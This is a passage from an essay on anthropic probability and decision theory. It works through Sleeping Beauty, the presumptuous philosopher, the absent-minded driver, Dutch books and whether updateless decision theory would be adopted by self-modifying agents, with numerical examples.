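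For example, suppose each buyer has an independent 50% chance of finding the coupon pretty and valuing it at 5p more. At prices below 2/3 or above 2/3 plus 5p, the two buyers can still adopt the linking that they will decide alike. Between those prices, assuming this no longer makes it true. Different agents may also prefer different linkings, and Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without a fair way to divide the gains. Dai had the same difficulty with players who run different programs.

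### Bets about the size of the world

For the presumptuous philosopher, who relies on SIA, Armstrong supposes that the smaller of the two possible universes contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. (If each contained exactly one, SIA itself would give even odds. The philosopher would be more likely to exist in the larger universe but less likely to be that particular observer, and the two effects would cancel.)

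A philosopher who adds up everyone's welfare will bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. This no longer looks like overconfidence about physics, because if the larger universe is real, a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet, and he cares about all of them. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds. But by Armstrong's own analysis of the coupon, this is true only of psychological selfishness, since the physically selfish Beauty bet like a thirder.

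Two years before Armstrong's first version, Dai (2009) made a similar argument in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*. In Dai's example, the physicists can test the theories for one dollar. They can instead skip the test and build a power plant on the assumption that the larger universe is real, but the plant will kill someone if they are wrong. An updateless agent gives each theory a probability of 1/2, but its algorithm runs about a trillion times as often in the larger universe. Skipping the test therefore saves a dollar for each of a trillion people in the larger universe but kills one person in the smaller one. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile is an ethical question, and Dai wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems".

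This lets us use our intuitions about either subject to test our views about the other. A reader of Dai's post noted that anyone who accepts SIA and maximises utility must be willing to take a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar. Many people would find that harder to accept than the philosopher's confidence about cosmology.

The doomsday argument becomes a choice between coupons. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of surviving for a long time, in which case there will be ten times as many people in total as there will be if it dies out early. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives. The other pays £1 on the toss of a fair coin that has nothing to do with survival. An agent who cares about average welfare counts a pound as ten times more valuable in the small population, because it raises the average by ten times as much. Taking the value of a pound in the large population as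 1, the survival coupon is worth

1/2 × 1 = 0.5,

and the other is worth

1/2 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 10) = 2.75.

She will choose the second coupon, as if she thought survival were unlikely. But she gives survival a probability of exactly 1/2 and is only avoiding prizes that pay out when there are many people to share them. Armstrong concludes that the argument gives no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants. This explains the betting behaviour, but someone persuaded by the original argument will say that it was about the chance of extinction rather than how to bet.

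### Green rooms and red rooms

So far, an updateful Beauty could have bought the right coupons with a suitable choice of probability. Yudkowsky described a harder case in 2009. An experimenter copies you until there are twenty of you, and puts each copy in a room. If a certain coin landed heads, eighteen of the rooms are green and two are red. If it landed tails, two are green and eighteen are red. You wake in a green room. Nine tenths of the copies who see green do so on heads, so it seems natural to revise your probability for heads from 50% to 90%. (The "coin" is a binary digit of pi that you haven't worked out, so you can't suppose that it comes up both ways in different branches of the world.)

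The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept an offer. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all the copies. On heads, accepting gains them a total of $18 − $6 = $12, and on tails it loses them $54 − $2 = $52.

- Before the experiment, accepting is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20.
- In a green room, accepting is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60.

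You would want your copies to refuse, but each of them will want to accept after updating. Yudkowsky first suspected that he had counted the copies' winnings too many times. He then found that the problem also arises for an agent who cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If accepting creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, its expected value is −1 paperclip before the update and +0.6 after it.

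An updateless agent refuses, because the policy "accept on seeing green" is worth −$20. The agent can respond to the colour of the room, but both worlds contain copies in green rooms, so its policy for green affects what happens in both. Somebody is certain to see green in either world, so the fact that somebody does leaves the chances even. Accepting relies on the 90% figure, which comes only from counting rooms, to weigh payments that the experimenter makes once for the whole group.

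The result is different if each copy in a green room makes a separate bet, winning $1 on heads and losing $3 on tails, and the people in red rooms are not involved. The policy of accepting is now worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 6, or +$6. A copy who updates to 90% confidence in heads expects to gain 0.9 − 0.3, or 60 cents, and also accepts. The update gives the right answer because the total payment grows with the number of people who see green.

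Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The value of accepting is then 0.9 × 12/18 + 0.1 × (−52)/2, or −$2, so the copies refuse. Yudkowsky initially disliked the idea. The rule works here only because the shares cancel out the counting of rooms that produced the 90%.

### Ten donors

Yudkowsky took the case as an argument against updating on anthropic evidence. Psy-Kosh, a commenter, asked why it was anthropic. Twenty ordinary people could meet beforehand, agree on a plan, and then each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red ones or the reverse. If everyone with a green marble gets the same offer, the numbers are the same as in the original case.

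In another reader's simpler version, ten people who want to help a charity sit in separate rooms while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them is picked at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, nine are. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say yea, the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

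Beforehand, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should plan to say nay. But a woman who learns that she is a decider has ordinary evidence for tails, since nine people in ten become deciders on tails and only one in ten on heads. Her probability for tails should rise to 90%, which makes yea seem to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

Nobody has copied her or tampered with her memory, so it would be odd to deny that tails is 90% likely. The mistake must be somewhere else. If all ten people reason the same way, her reasoning also determines what happens when she isn't a decider.

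| Case | Prior probability | Yea compared with nay | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, she is a decider | 0.45 | +$300 | +$135 |
| Heads, she is a decider | 0.05 | −$600 | −$30 |
| Tails, she is not a decider | 0.05 | +$300 | +$15 |
| Heads, she is not a decider | 0.45 | −$600 | −$270 |

The four rows add up to −$150, the difference between $550 and $700. When she updates, she keeps only the top two rows, which favour yea. But most of the harm from the shared reasoning is in the bottom row, because on heads the person who says yea is usually someone else.

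She can also avoid the mistake by taking the other people's answers as fixed. If the group planned to say nay, her saying yea would be worth 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100, or $10, because the deciders would disagree on tails. Saying nay is worth $700, so she keeps to the plan even though she is 90% sure of tails. If the others were all going to say yea, she would do best to say yea too, so the group needs to agree on the better plan beforehand. The mistake comes from combining a probability based on her own position with a choice that she treats as everyone's.

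Neither copying nor the 90% is therefore the source of the problem. *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* discusses both versions and takes them as evidence that such paradoxes are not peculiar to anthropics. Another commenter decided that the donors' problem was anthropic after all, because anthropic problems had always been about an algorithm finding the other algorithms whose decisions vary with its own, not about consciousness or existing. Either way, Psy-Kosh's version weakens the case against self-locating probabilities in particular, because if Yudkowsky's result were a reason to abandon them, it would also be a reason to abandon the donor's ordinary evidence about a coin.

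### Are the probabilities only preferences?

The coupon bet suggests that halfers and thirders may just care about their copies in different ways, without disagreeing about any fact. Perhaps "self-locating probability" is a misleading name for such a preference.

Armstrong goes nearly this far in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, where he says that anthropic probability "is not a coherent concept". Suppose a machine duplicates you immediately if a coin landed tails, but after a minute if it landed heads. During the first minute, under SIA, you should think tails is twice as likely as heads, even though you know you will think they are equally likely once the minute ends. Under SSA, you can change the probability of a past event. Suppose a coin toss has already produced one copy of you on heads or ten on tails, and you know that you are either the only copy or the last of the ten.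 SSA favours heads by ten to one. If you now pull a lever that makes nine more copies only if the coin landed heads, the odds become even.

Some readers thought these results were strange but tolerable. One explained the first result as a loss of information, since a person who may have become a duplicate used to know that she wasn't one. Armstrong replied that the coin toss is in the past and that the duplicates remember everything the original knew. The paradoxes seem too weak to prove incoherence. Elga accepted a foreseeable change of this kind in Beauty's case without concluding that she has no probability.

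The coupon bet doesn't prove it either. It shows that bets can't separate a belief about tails from a concern for the people who exist on tails, but a Beauty who is clear about her values and buys at the right prices may still wonder whether it is Monday. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the view that beliefs are reasonable only if they lead to good choices, because a person's beliefs about the world would then have to vary with how altruistic they are. Armstrong can reply that ADT doesn't adjust Beauty's beliefs to suit her values, because it gives her no self-locating beliefs. That makes ADT consistent, but it doesn't show that Beauty has nothing to believe about whether it is Monday.

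One critic of the preference view said there must be a right answer, because a person who went through many such experiments would observe some definite frequency. Dai replied that we can already say, from the outside, which observers will remember which frequencies. He imagined a man called A. In each round, a machine makes two copies of him, B and C, and each of the three guesses whether he is A before finding out. For each correct guess, a fresh copy of the guesser eats a cake. At the end of the round, everyone except A is deleted. The man who survives a hundred rounds remembers having been A every time. But if everyone guesses "not A", two copies eat cake in each round, compared with one if everyone guesses "A".

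The critic answered that killing observers to change the frequency is cheating, and that other ways of counting would give A a frequency of one third. Dai's example supports only the conclusion that a survivor can't work out how to bet from the frequency he remembers unless we have already decided which observers to count.

Dai does not fully accept the preference view himself. In 2009 he thought it was on the right track, although he wavered about how to use it. In 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he asked whether different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. People do have opinions about total and average welfare, and moral philosophers have given reasons for them that don't mention copies. But hardly anyone has a settled preference between physical and psychological selfishness.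 Someone trying to form one may ask how likely they are to be in the world with two people, and then their preference will depend on the probability it was supposed to replace.

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) suggests that these probabilities might also come from experience. It describes a game that players can repeat without forgetting anything. In each round, a player has a small chance of being turned into many copies. Suppose the odds of copying are 1 to 10 and there are 100 copies. Before each round, the player chooses between a dollar for each copy if the copying happens and a dollar for herself if it doesn't. SSA gives copying a probability of 1/11, so it favours betting against it. SIA multiplies the weight of the copying outcome by 100, which makes the odds 100 to 10, or a probability of 10/11, so it favours betting on copying.

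Now take an updateless agent that values each of its eventual copies by the average of the weights that SSA and SIA would give it. At the start, both bets are worth the same. After one round, consider an instance that remembers the copying. SSA gave that outcome a weight of 1/11 and SIA gave it 10/11, so ten elevenths of the value of this instance's descendants now comes from SIA. Betting on copying again is worth

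10/11 × 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/11 = 101/121, or about 0.83,

and betting against it is worth about 0.17. An instance that remembers no copying faces the opposite numbers and bets against it. After eight rounds, one that remembers five copyings will bet on another.

Each instance therefore bets as if it were learning which assumption is true, although the agent's values never change. As in Dai's urn of coloured balls, an instance's decision affects only its own descendants, and the weights on those descendants depend on what has happened to the instance so far.

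It is less clear that the agent has learned anything. In the discussion under *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, one reader pointed out that the right choice of values over copies can imitate any way of updating, including ways that break the rules of probability. The author presented this flexibility as a strength, since the agent could also give a third of its weight to physical continuity and would then seem to learn that view too. Another reader asked whether he could find out for himself which assumption is true, and was told he could if he were able to upload his mind and copy it. But if many people did this, most of the resulting agents would believe SIA, while most of the original people would have descendants who mostly believed SSA.

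Two instances can know the entire history of the game, including each other's memories, and still bet in opposite ways because they have different positions in it. Ordinary evidence doesn't usually work like that. The game does show that an updateless agent need not always bet on its own position in the same way. But the agent seems to learn only because it began by giving some weight to both assumptions. An agent that gave no weight to SIA would bet against copying however often it happened. So Dai's question about where the preferences come from also applies to the starting weights.

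## Whether agents who do locate themselves can choose as well

The absent-minded driver went wrong by combining his probability of being at the first junction with a choice that covered both junctions. UDT drops the probability. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, keeps it but limits the choice to the junction where the driver is. The paper grants that he has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but denies that this produces any inconsistency. If that is right, an agent may be able to choose as well as UDT does without becoming updateless, as long as it pairs its beliefs about where it is with a suitable theory of choice.

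### One junction at a time

Their central claim is that a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, 1997). He also knows that he will reason the same way at the other junction, so he should treat his choice there as fixed and ask whether he could gain by choosing differently at this one.

Suppose the driver planned in the bar to continue with probability 2/3. Getting home is worth 4, the motel is worth 1 and the disastrous area is worth 0. He gives probability 3/5 to being at the first junction.

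- If he is at the first junction, turning off is worth 0. Continuing takes him to the second, where he will continue with probability 2/3, so it is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.
- If he is at the second junction, turning off is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1.

He doesn't know which junction it is, so he averages:

- Turn off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equally good, and so is any lottery between them, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. In his earlier calculation, where he seemed to gain by continuing less often, he assumed that changing his mind here would also change what he did at the other junction.

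The tie isn't a coincidence. If he continues with probability p at the other junction, he is at the first one with probability 1/(1 + p), and continuing beats turning off by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

The top line is the slope of 4p − 3p², which he maximised in the bar. When p is too low, he has a reason to continue, and when it is too high, he has a reason to turn off. Under the best plan, he has no reason to prefer either. But this depends on his having the right belief about which junction he is at. A driver who follows Lewis gives the first junction a probability of 2/3 under the same plan. He values turning off at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he always continues.

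Piccione and Rubinstein thought these assumptions were plausible but not compulsory. The driver will soon face identical circumstances, so they asked why he should treat a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence about how he will act later. An evidential decision theorist would ask the same thing.

They also proposed a test. The driver has a program that works out the rational lottery between turning off and continuing, and he runs it at each junction. He can then type Y to accept its answer, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. Typing Y is worth 1.6 and typing N is worth 1.8, as in his original recalculation, but now the driver can change his behaviour at both junctions, so the plan that was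 best at the bar seems to fail after all.

But the keyboard also gives the driver plans that he didn't have in the bar. If he types Y with probability q each time he sees the question, the trip is worth 1 + q − (2/3)q² at the start. This is about 1.333 if he always types Y, but it reaches its highest value, 1.375, when q is 3/4. He is therefore right to type N sometimes. Once he expects to type Y with probability 3/4, the two answers are worth the same at a junction, so the tie reappears at the best plan for the new problem.

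The reply fails if the driver can't randomize. Even if he treats his choice at the other junction as fixed, he still has a reason to abandon either of his two plans once he reaches a junction. Dai's post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists this as one of the approach's drawbacks. An updateless driver just continues. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Aumann and his colleagues had suggested that the case without randomizing was not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that rational choice is always choice from a given set of options, which need not include randomizing. That seems right, since a driver who can't randomize still has to choose.

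Even when the plan is stable, the driver's expectations change. He values the trip at 4/3 while in the bar and at 1.6 when he reaches a junction. Grove and Halpern, whom Piccione and Rubinstein quote, pointed out that once he was on the road he would refuse to give up the trip for 4/3, even though he had thought that price fair in the bar.

Beliefs can change like this even when there is no decision to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a car that turns off with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. At the start, its passenger assigns probability 1/2 to leaving at the first junction, 1/4 to leaving at the second and 1/4 to driving past both. When she notices that she is at a junction but can't tell which, she should assign probability 2/3 to its being the first, and each of the three outcomes then has probability 1/3.

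### Which beliefs go with which theory

The driver's result depended on combining CDT with a thirder's way of counting. In *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), the philosopher Rachael Briggs asked more generally which combinations protect Sleeping Beauty from a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look good when offered but together lose money whatever happens.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates one of Briggs's examples, in which each stake includes a small extra amount to make the bet attractive. If that amount is $1, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

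The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. Suppose that she is a thirder who uses EDT. When she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3, and she treats accepting the bet now as proof that she also accepts it at the other waking. Tails would therefore bring her $12, and the waking bet is worth

1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67.

She accepts, and loses $2 overall whichever way the coin lands. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12.

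A halfer who uses CDT loses money on a different pair of bets, however the coin lands. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that loses $14 on heads and wins $16 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered a bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. She considers only what her present decision causes, so she counts the $9 loss once and values the bet at $1. But if the coin landed tails, she accepts the bet twice and loses $18. She ends up $3 poorer on heads and $2 poorer on tails.

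| Theory of choice | Probability of tails | Value of the bet that loses $19 or wins $6 | Value of the bet that wins $11 or loses $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | −$6.50 | +$1.00 |
| CDT | 2/3 | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
| EDT | 1/2 | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |
| EDT | 2/3 | +$1.67 | −$8.33 |

CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing refuse both waking bets. A policy of accepting either bet is worth −$3.50 when judged from Sunday, and the evidential halfer calculates the same value. The causal thirder's figure is that amount divided by 1.5, the average number of wakings, so it is also a loss. As with the coupons, the evidential thirder errs by counting the extra waking twice, and the causal halfer errs by leaving it out. Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should prefer thirding and evidential decision theorists should prefer halfing.

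The 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* notes that such bets at first seemed to support thirders, until Joseph Halpern showed that a thirder can lose too. The post denies that a sure loss proves Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. Briggs's result explains why the bets seemed to count against both sides, since neither belief determines which bets Beauty should accept without a theory of choice.

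The driver can also use the other safe combination. As an evidential halfer, he gives each possible trip the probability it had in the bar and counts its payoff once, even if the trip passes through both junctions. His expected payoff at a junction is again 4p − 3p², so he continues with probability 2/3. The method also works without a coin, because he then compares always continuing with always turning off.

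However, the protection is less secure for EDT than it looks. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that some sets of bets lead evidential halfers and thirders alike to a sure loss. These bets rely on wakings where Beauty has different but "symmetric" information, so her choice at one is still evidence of her choice at the other.

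Painting the rooms different colours is enough to bring back Briggs's loss. Suppose that on heads Beauty wakes once, in a red or a blue room chosen at random, and on tails she wakes once in each, in random order. She now wakes in a red room. This was certain to happen at some point on tails but had only an even chance on heads, so a halfer who updates only by ruling out the worlds in which she never sees red now gives tails a probability of 2/3.

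The colour has no effect on the bet, so accepting it in the red room is strong evidence that she also accepts it in the blue room. She again expects $12 on tails, values the waking bet at $1.67 and loses $2 overall. A causal thirder still refuses the bet. An updateless Beauty also refuses, because she compares policies that cover both the red and blue rooms.

### Ratifying a policy

The driver's tie is an instance of a theorem that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in their original paper. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later extended it in work on whether choices made from the agent's own position can be reasonable ex ante. Both results concern games of imperfect recall, in which a player may forget something she once knew. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates them using two definitions.

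Generalised thirding is a rule for self-locating probabilities. If E[#(s)] is the average number of times the agent will be in situation s under its policy, its probability of being in s now is

P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)], where the sum covers every situation s′ in which it decides.

For the driver, this gives the familiar 3/5.

A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it in every other decision has no reason to depart from it in the current one. CDT measures the gain from a departure by changing one decision and holding the others fixed.

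Now suppose that everything in the world that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Then a policy is ratifiable under CDT with generalised thirding if and only if no slight shift towards any act would begin to raise its ex ante value. The proof idea is fairly simple:

1. Change the policy so that at every decision the agent does some act a with a small extra probability ε.
2. When ε is tiny, the agent will almost never depart from the old policy twice in one history. The change in ex ante value is therefore about ε times a sum over all situations, in which each term is the average number of visits multiplied by the gain from doing a there once.
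3. Generalised thirding uses those same numbers of visits, divided by the average number of decisions. So the gain that CDT calculates for a is the slope of the ex ante value divided by the average number of decisions.

No shift can improve a policy that is already the best, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the agent can randomize afresh at each decision, which is why it fails for the driver without a coin. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* adds another condition. The situations that the agent confuses must divide into separate groups, so that if he can't tell X from Y at X, he can't tell them apart at Y either. Without this condition, Board found a case in which the best plan from the bar is no longer optimal on the road.

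The theorem does not guarantee that a ratifiable policy is a good one. Suppose someone waits at both junctions and offers the driver 1.5 to give up the trip. Selling at the first junction would get him 1.5 for certain, which is more than the 4/3 he can expect from driving. But if he expects to refuse at the other junction, he values continuing the trip at 1.6, so he refuses here as well. If he instead expects to sell, he knows that he must be at the first junction, where refusing gives him only a 2/3 chance of receiving the offer again. That chance is worth 1, so he sells. Both policies are ratifiable, and his calculation at the junction gives him no reason to choose selling, the better policy, over refusing.

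The driver could choose the better policy before setting out. Aumann and colleagues accept that he can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, because he is absent-minded. But he would then be relying on the updateless calculation to pick his policy, and using CDT with thirding only to check, at each junction, that he has no reason to change it. Dai complained that Aumann and colleagues never explained why the driver shouldn't carry out the plan he made in the bar.

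EDT with halfing can also settle on a worse choice when the agent has several situations to plan for. In the earlier case, where the agent must name $10 or $20 after seeing a coin, an agent that expects its counterpart to name $10 will do the same, and both lose $10 as a result. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats both combinations as equilibrium concepts that are alternatives to ex ante optimality.

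Such equilibria are useful where nobody can compare every plan, since checking for improvements near a plan is often easier than finding the best plan. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extended the one-junction-at-a-time approach to many players and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, lists team games alongside the driver as examples of imperfect recall, which resembles Isbell's idea of the forgetful player as an organisation.

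### Believing that you may be a prediction

So far, everything that depends on the agent has been a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can do as well when the dependence comes from a predictor or from someone who merely thinks in a similar way. They propose describing the predictor as running simulations and having the agent consider that it may be in one.

Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. We can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the closed box with $1 million. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes that box alone. This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, because the agent decides once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation. In that case, taking one box causes $1 million to appear, and otherwise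 it costs the agent the $1,000 in the other box. Taking one box is therefore better by

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

Judged ex ante, one-boxing is better by $750,000 − $251,000, or $499,000, which is again 1.5 times the thirder's figure. A halfer assigns a probability of only 1/4 to being the simulation. She also takes one box here, but if the open box held $400,000, she would take both and give up $100,000 on average.

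In general, the predictor's behaviour is some function F of the probabilities in the agent's policy. If F can arise from sampling the agent's act a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results, the simulation method works directly and all ex ante optimal policies are ratifiable. If F is only continuous, increasingly accurate simulation models have best policies that approach those for the real problem. If F is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can define suitable beliefs without approximating the problem. These beliefs include a rule for how the agent's act would affect the predictor's act. If F is discontinuous, however, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make CDT compatible with the ex ante optimal policy.

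Their Prisoner's Dilemma between twins shows how poor a ratifiable policy can be. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, with a drug in between to erase her memory, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

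F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times for each decision, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Two decisions require six simulations, so Dorothea assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being the real one. Her ex ante value is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Ratifiable? |
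|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

Both the best policy and the worst are ratifiable. At 0.36, cooperating and defecting are worth the same to Dorothea if she holds the rest of her behaviour fixed, so she has no reason to change, even though any change of policy, in either direction, would improve her prospects. Always defecting is ratifiable because one simulation that cooperates can't change the majority when the other two defect. Always cooperating isn't ratifiable, because a single defection wouldn't change the majority either, and the real Dorothea gains 2 by defecting.

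The beliefs themselves are also somewhat suspect. Cooper and colleagues point out that if some number of simulations can explain the predictor's behaviour, a larger number can too, because she may run extra ones and ignore them. In the original Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor and one simulation, the agent is real with probability 1/2. If the predictor runs nine more simulations and ignores them, the probability is 1/11. The ratifiable policies are the same in both models.

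Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason to accept such beliefs even when nobody runs a simulation: perhaps an agent should treat anything that is certain to act as it does as an exact copy of itself. Someone who already identifies with her algorithm may find this natural. But if a person doubts that she could be a thought in a predictor's mind, learning that this belief would make CDT take one box won't make her more confident of it.

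### Updating anyway

Briggs's results might suggest that we should choose our self-locating beliefs to suit our theory of choice. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the method behind such arguments. We invent a decision problem, work out what Beauty would do under each candidate belief, and then ask whether that is reasonable.

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects this method in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). He defends evidential decision theorists who accept SIA, or SSA with a broad reference class, including the Beauty who lost $2 for certain. He argues that if she can commit on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the waking bet, because she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money. If she can't commit, in his view, she should do what is best given her beliefs when she wakes.

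The calculation supports him more than one might expect. When she is offered the waking bet, she may regret the Sunday bet but can no longer undo it. If she refuses the waking bet, she gains $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is an expected loss of $3.67 at a probability of 2/3 for tails. If she accepts, she loses $2 for certain, which is better given her current probabilities.

DiGiovanni also thinks it would be strange for beliefs to depend on a theory of choice. Someone who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have to adjust her confidence about a coin as she changed her mind about decision theory. And there are reasons for the beliefs that don't involve betting. Suppose that a world w contains n observers, of whom m see what I see. The probability that I would see it is then

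P(I exist | w) × m/n,

as long as I was equally likely to be any of the n observers. If I was bound to exist, this is m/n, which gives SSA. If my chance of existing was proportional to n, it is proportional to m, which gives SIA. A critic in the comments said that DiGiovanni had simply assumed the "equally likely" step. He had admitted that the alternative, on which I could only ever have been the person I am, has some merit. But the argument at least concerns what to believe, as does the case that Ackermans makes against Lewisian halfers, which now includes a reply to a new defence of their view that Schwarz published in 2025.

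Refusing to update doesn't always protect an agent either. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people wait with their eyes closed while God tosses a coin. On heads, he puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and on tails he puts one on everybody. Anyone in red can take a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails.

A selfish woman sees that she is wearing a red jacket and is offered a deal that pays her $5 if a coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. If she refuses to update because somebody was bound to be in red, she values the deal at $2 and accepts. But before the toss, she had only a one in ten chance of getting a red jacket on heads and was certain to get one on tails, so a policy of accepting was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, or −25 cents. If she updates, she gives heads a probability of 1/11 and declines. UDT would also decline, so the example is no objection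 to it. It shows that an updateless agent must evaluate whole policies as well as keep its old probabilities.

The strongest reply to DiGiovanni uses a case he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. You give a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then outputs "true", and you have to decide what odds to bet at. Christiano thinks you should obviously bet as if the statement were 99% likely, and he objects that EDT with updating recommends far more extreme odds when you care equally about everyone who might benefit.

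Suppose there are a hundred copies of you, each with a calculator, and exactly ninety-nine of the calculators are right. Each copy whose calculator says "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $5,000 if it is false. You care about the copies' total winnings. Your calculator says "true", so you become 99% confident. You also reason that if you accept, ninety-nine copies accept when the statement is true, but only one does when it is false. The bet then seems to be worth

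0.99 × $99 − 0.01 × $5,000 = $48.01.

Suppose the copies do this with a thousand statements, half of which are true. They win $49,500 on the true ones and lose $2.5 million on the false ones. The true and false statements all belong to one world, so the copies can see the loss in their accounts. DiGiovanni dismissed Beauty's sure loss partly because the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist, but that reason doesn't apply here.

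A commenter compared the mistake of using both SIA and EDT to making purple paint by adding red both before and after the blue, when you should do only one. DiGiovanni replied that they aren't two ways of doing the same job, since SIA is about belief and EDT is about choice. He could also say that the copies should commit to a policy before they look at their calculators, in which case they would refuse the bet, as an updateless agent would.

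The calculator case doesn't show that the copies' 99% confidence is wrong, since 99 in 100 of them do have a calculator that is right. A copy that uses CDT with that confidence values the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $5,000, or about −$49, and refuses it. So DiGiovanni seems right that Beauty and the copies may keep their beliefs about where they are. His defence of how they bet is less convincing, because it works best when they had no chance to commit themselves, and anyone who expects a long series of such bets does have that chance.

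## Whether reflective agents would become updateless

An agent that expects many costly bets has a reason to commit itself in advance. Some people who discuss UDT think this reason applies very widely, so that any agent able to examine and rewrite its own way of deciding would end up updateless, whatever theory it started with. The argument has four steps:

1. An updateful agent foresees problems in which its later self, knowing more, will depart from the plan that it now prefers.
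2. It can bind that later self, or rewrite its own code, so that the later self follows the plan.
3. It can't list all such problems beforehand, so it adopts a general rule: always do what it would have wanted to commit itself to doing.
4. An agent with this rule has no reason to rewrite itself again, so the change lasts.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that uses EDT will refuse to pay once it has seen heads. Before the toss, it expects to be $4,950 better off if it would pay on heads, so it would like to commit to paying. An updateless agent pays even without a prior commitment.

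Not every updateful agent breaks its plans. An agent that uses what philosophers call sophisticated choice predicts what it will do later and makes only plans it expects to carry out, so it plans to refuse the mugger and then refuses. A reader made this point in the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Dai replied that if this agent could choose a new decision theory before the toss, it would still turn itself into an agent that pays. The first step should therefore be that the agent wishes its later self would act differently, whether or not it ever makes a plan and breaks it.

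The second step is easier for a program than for a person, who can make promises or sign contracts but can't edit her own code. Even an agent with complete control over its code might not rewrite itself to follow UDT.

### What CDT and EDT agents write

The entry *Son of CDT* in Arbital, an online reference work, is named after the successor that a CDT agent would write if it expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent judges each possible successor by the effects of writing it, so it matters whether the prediction is made before or after the agent writes the successor.

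Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon on Tuesday, and Omega will toss the coin for counterfactual mugging on Friday. Omega predicts what the agent would do by scanning its code.

If Omega makes the scan on Wednesday, it scans the new code. Writing code that pays then causes the average gain of $4,950, so the agent writes it.

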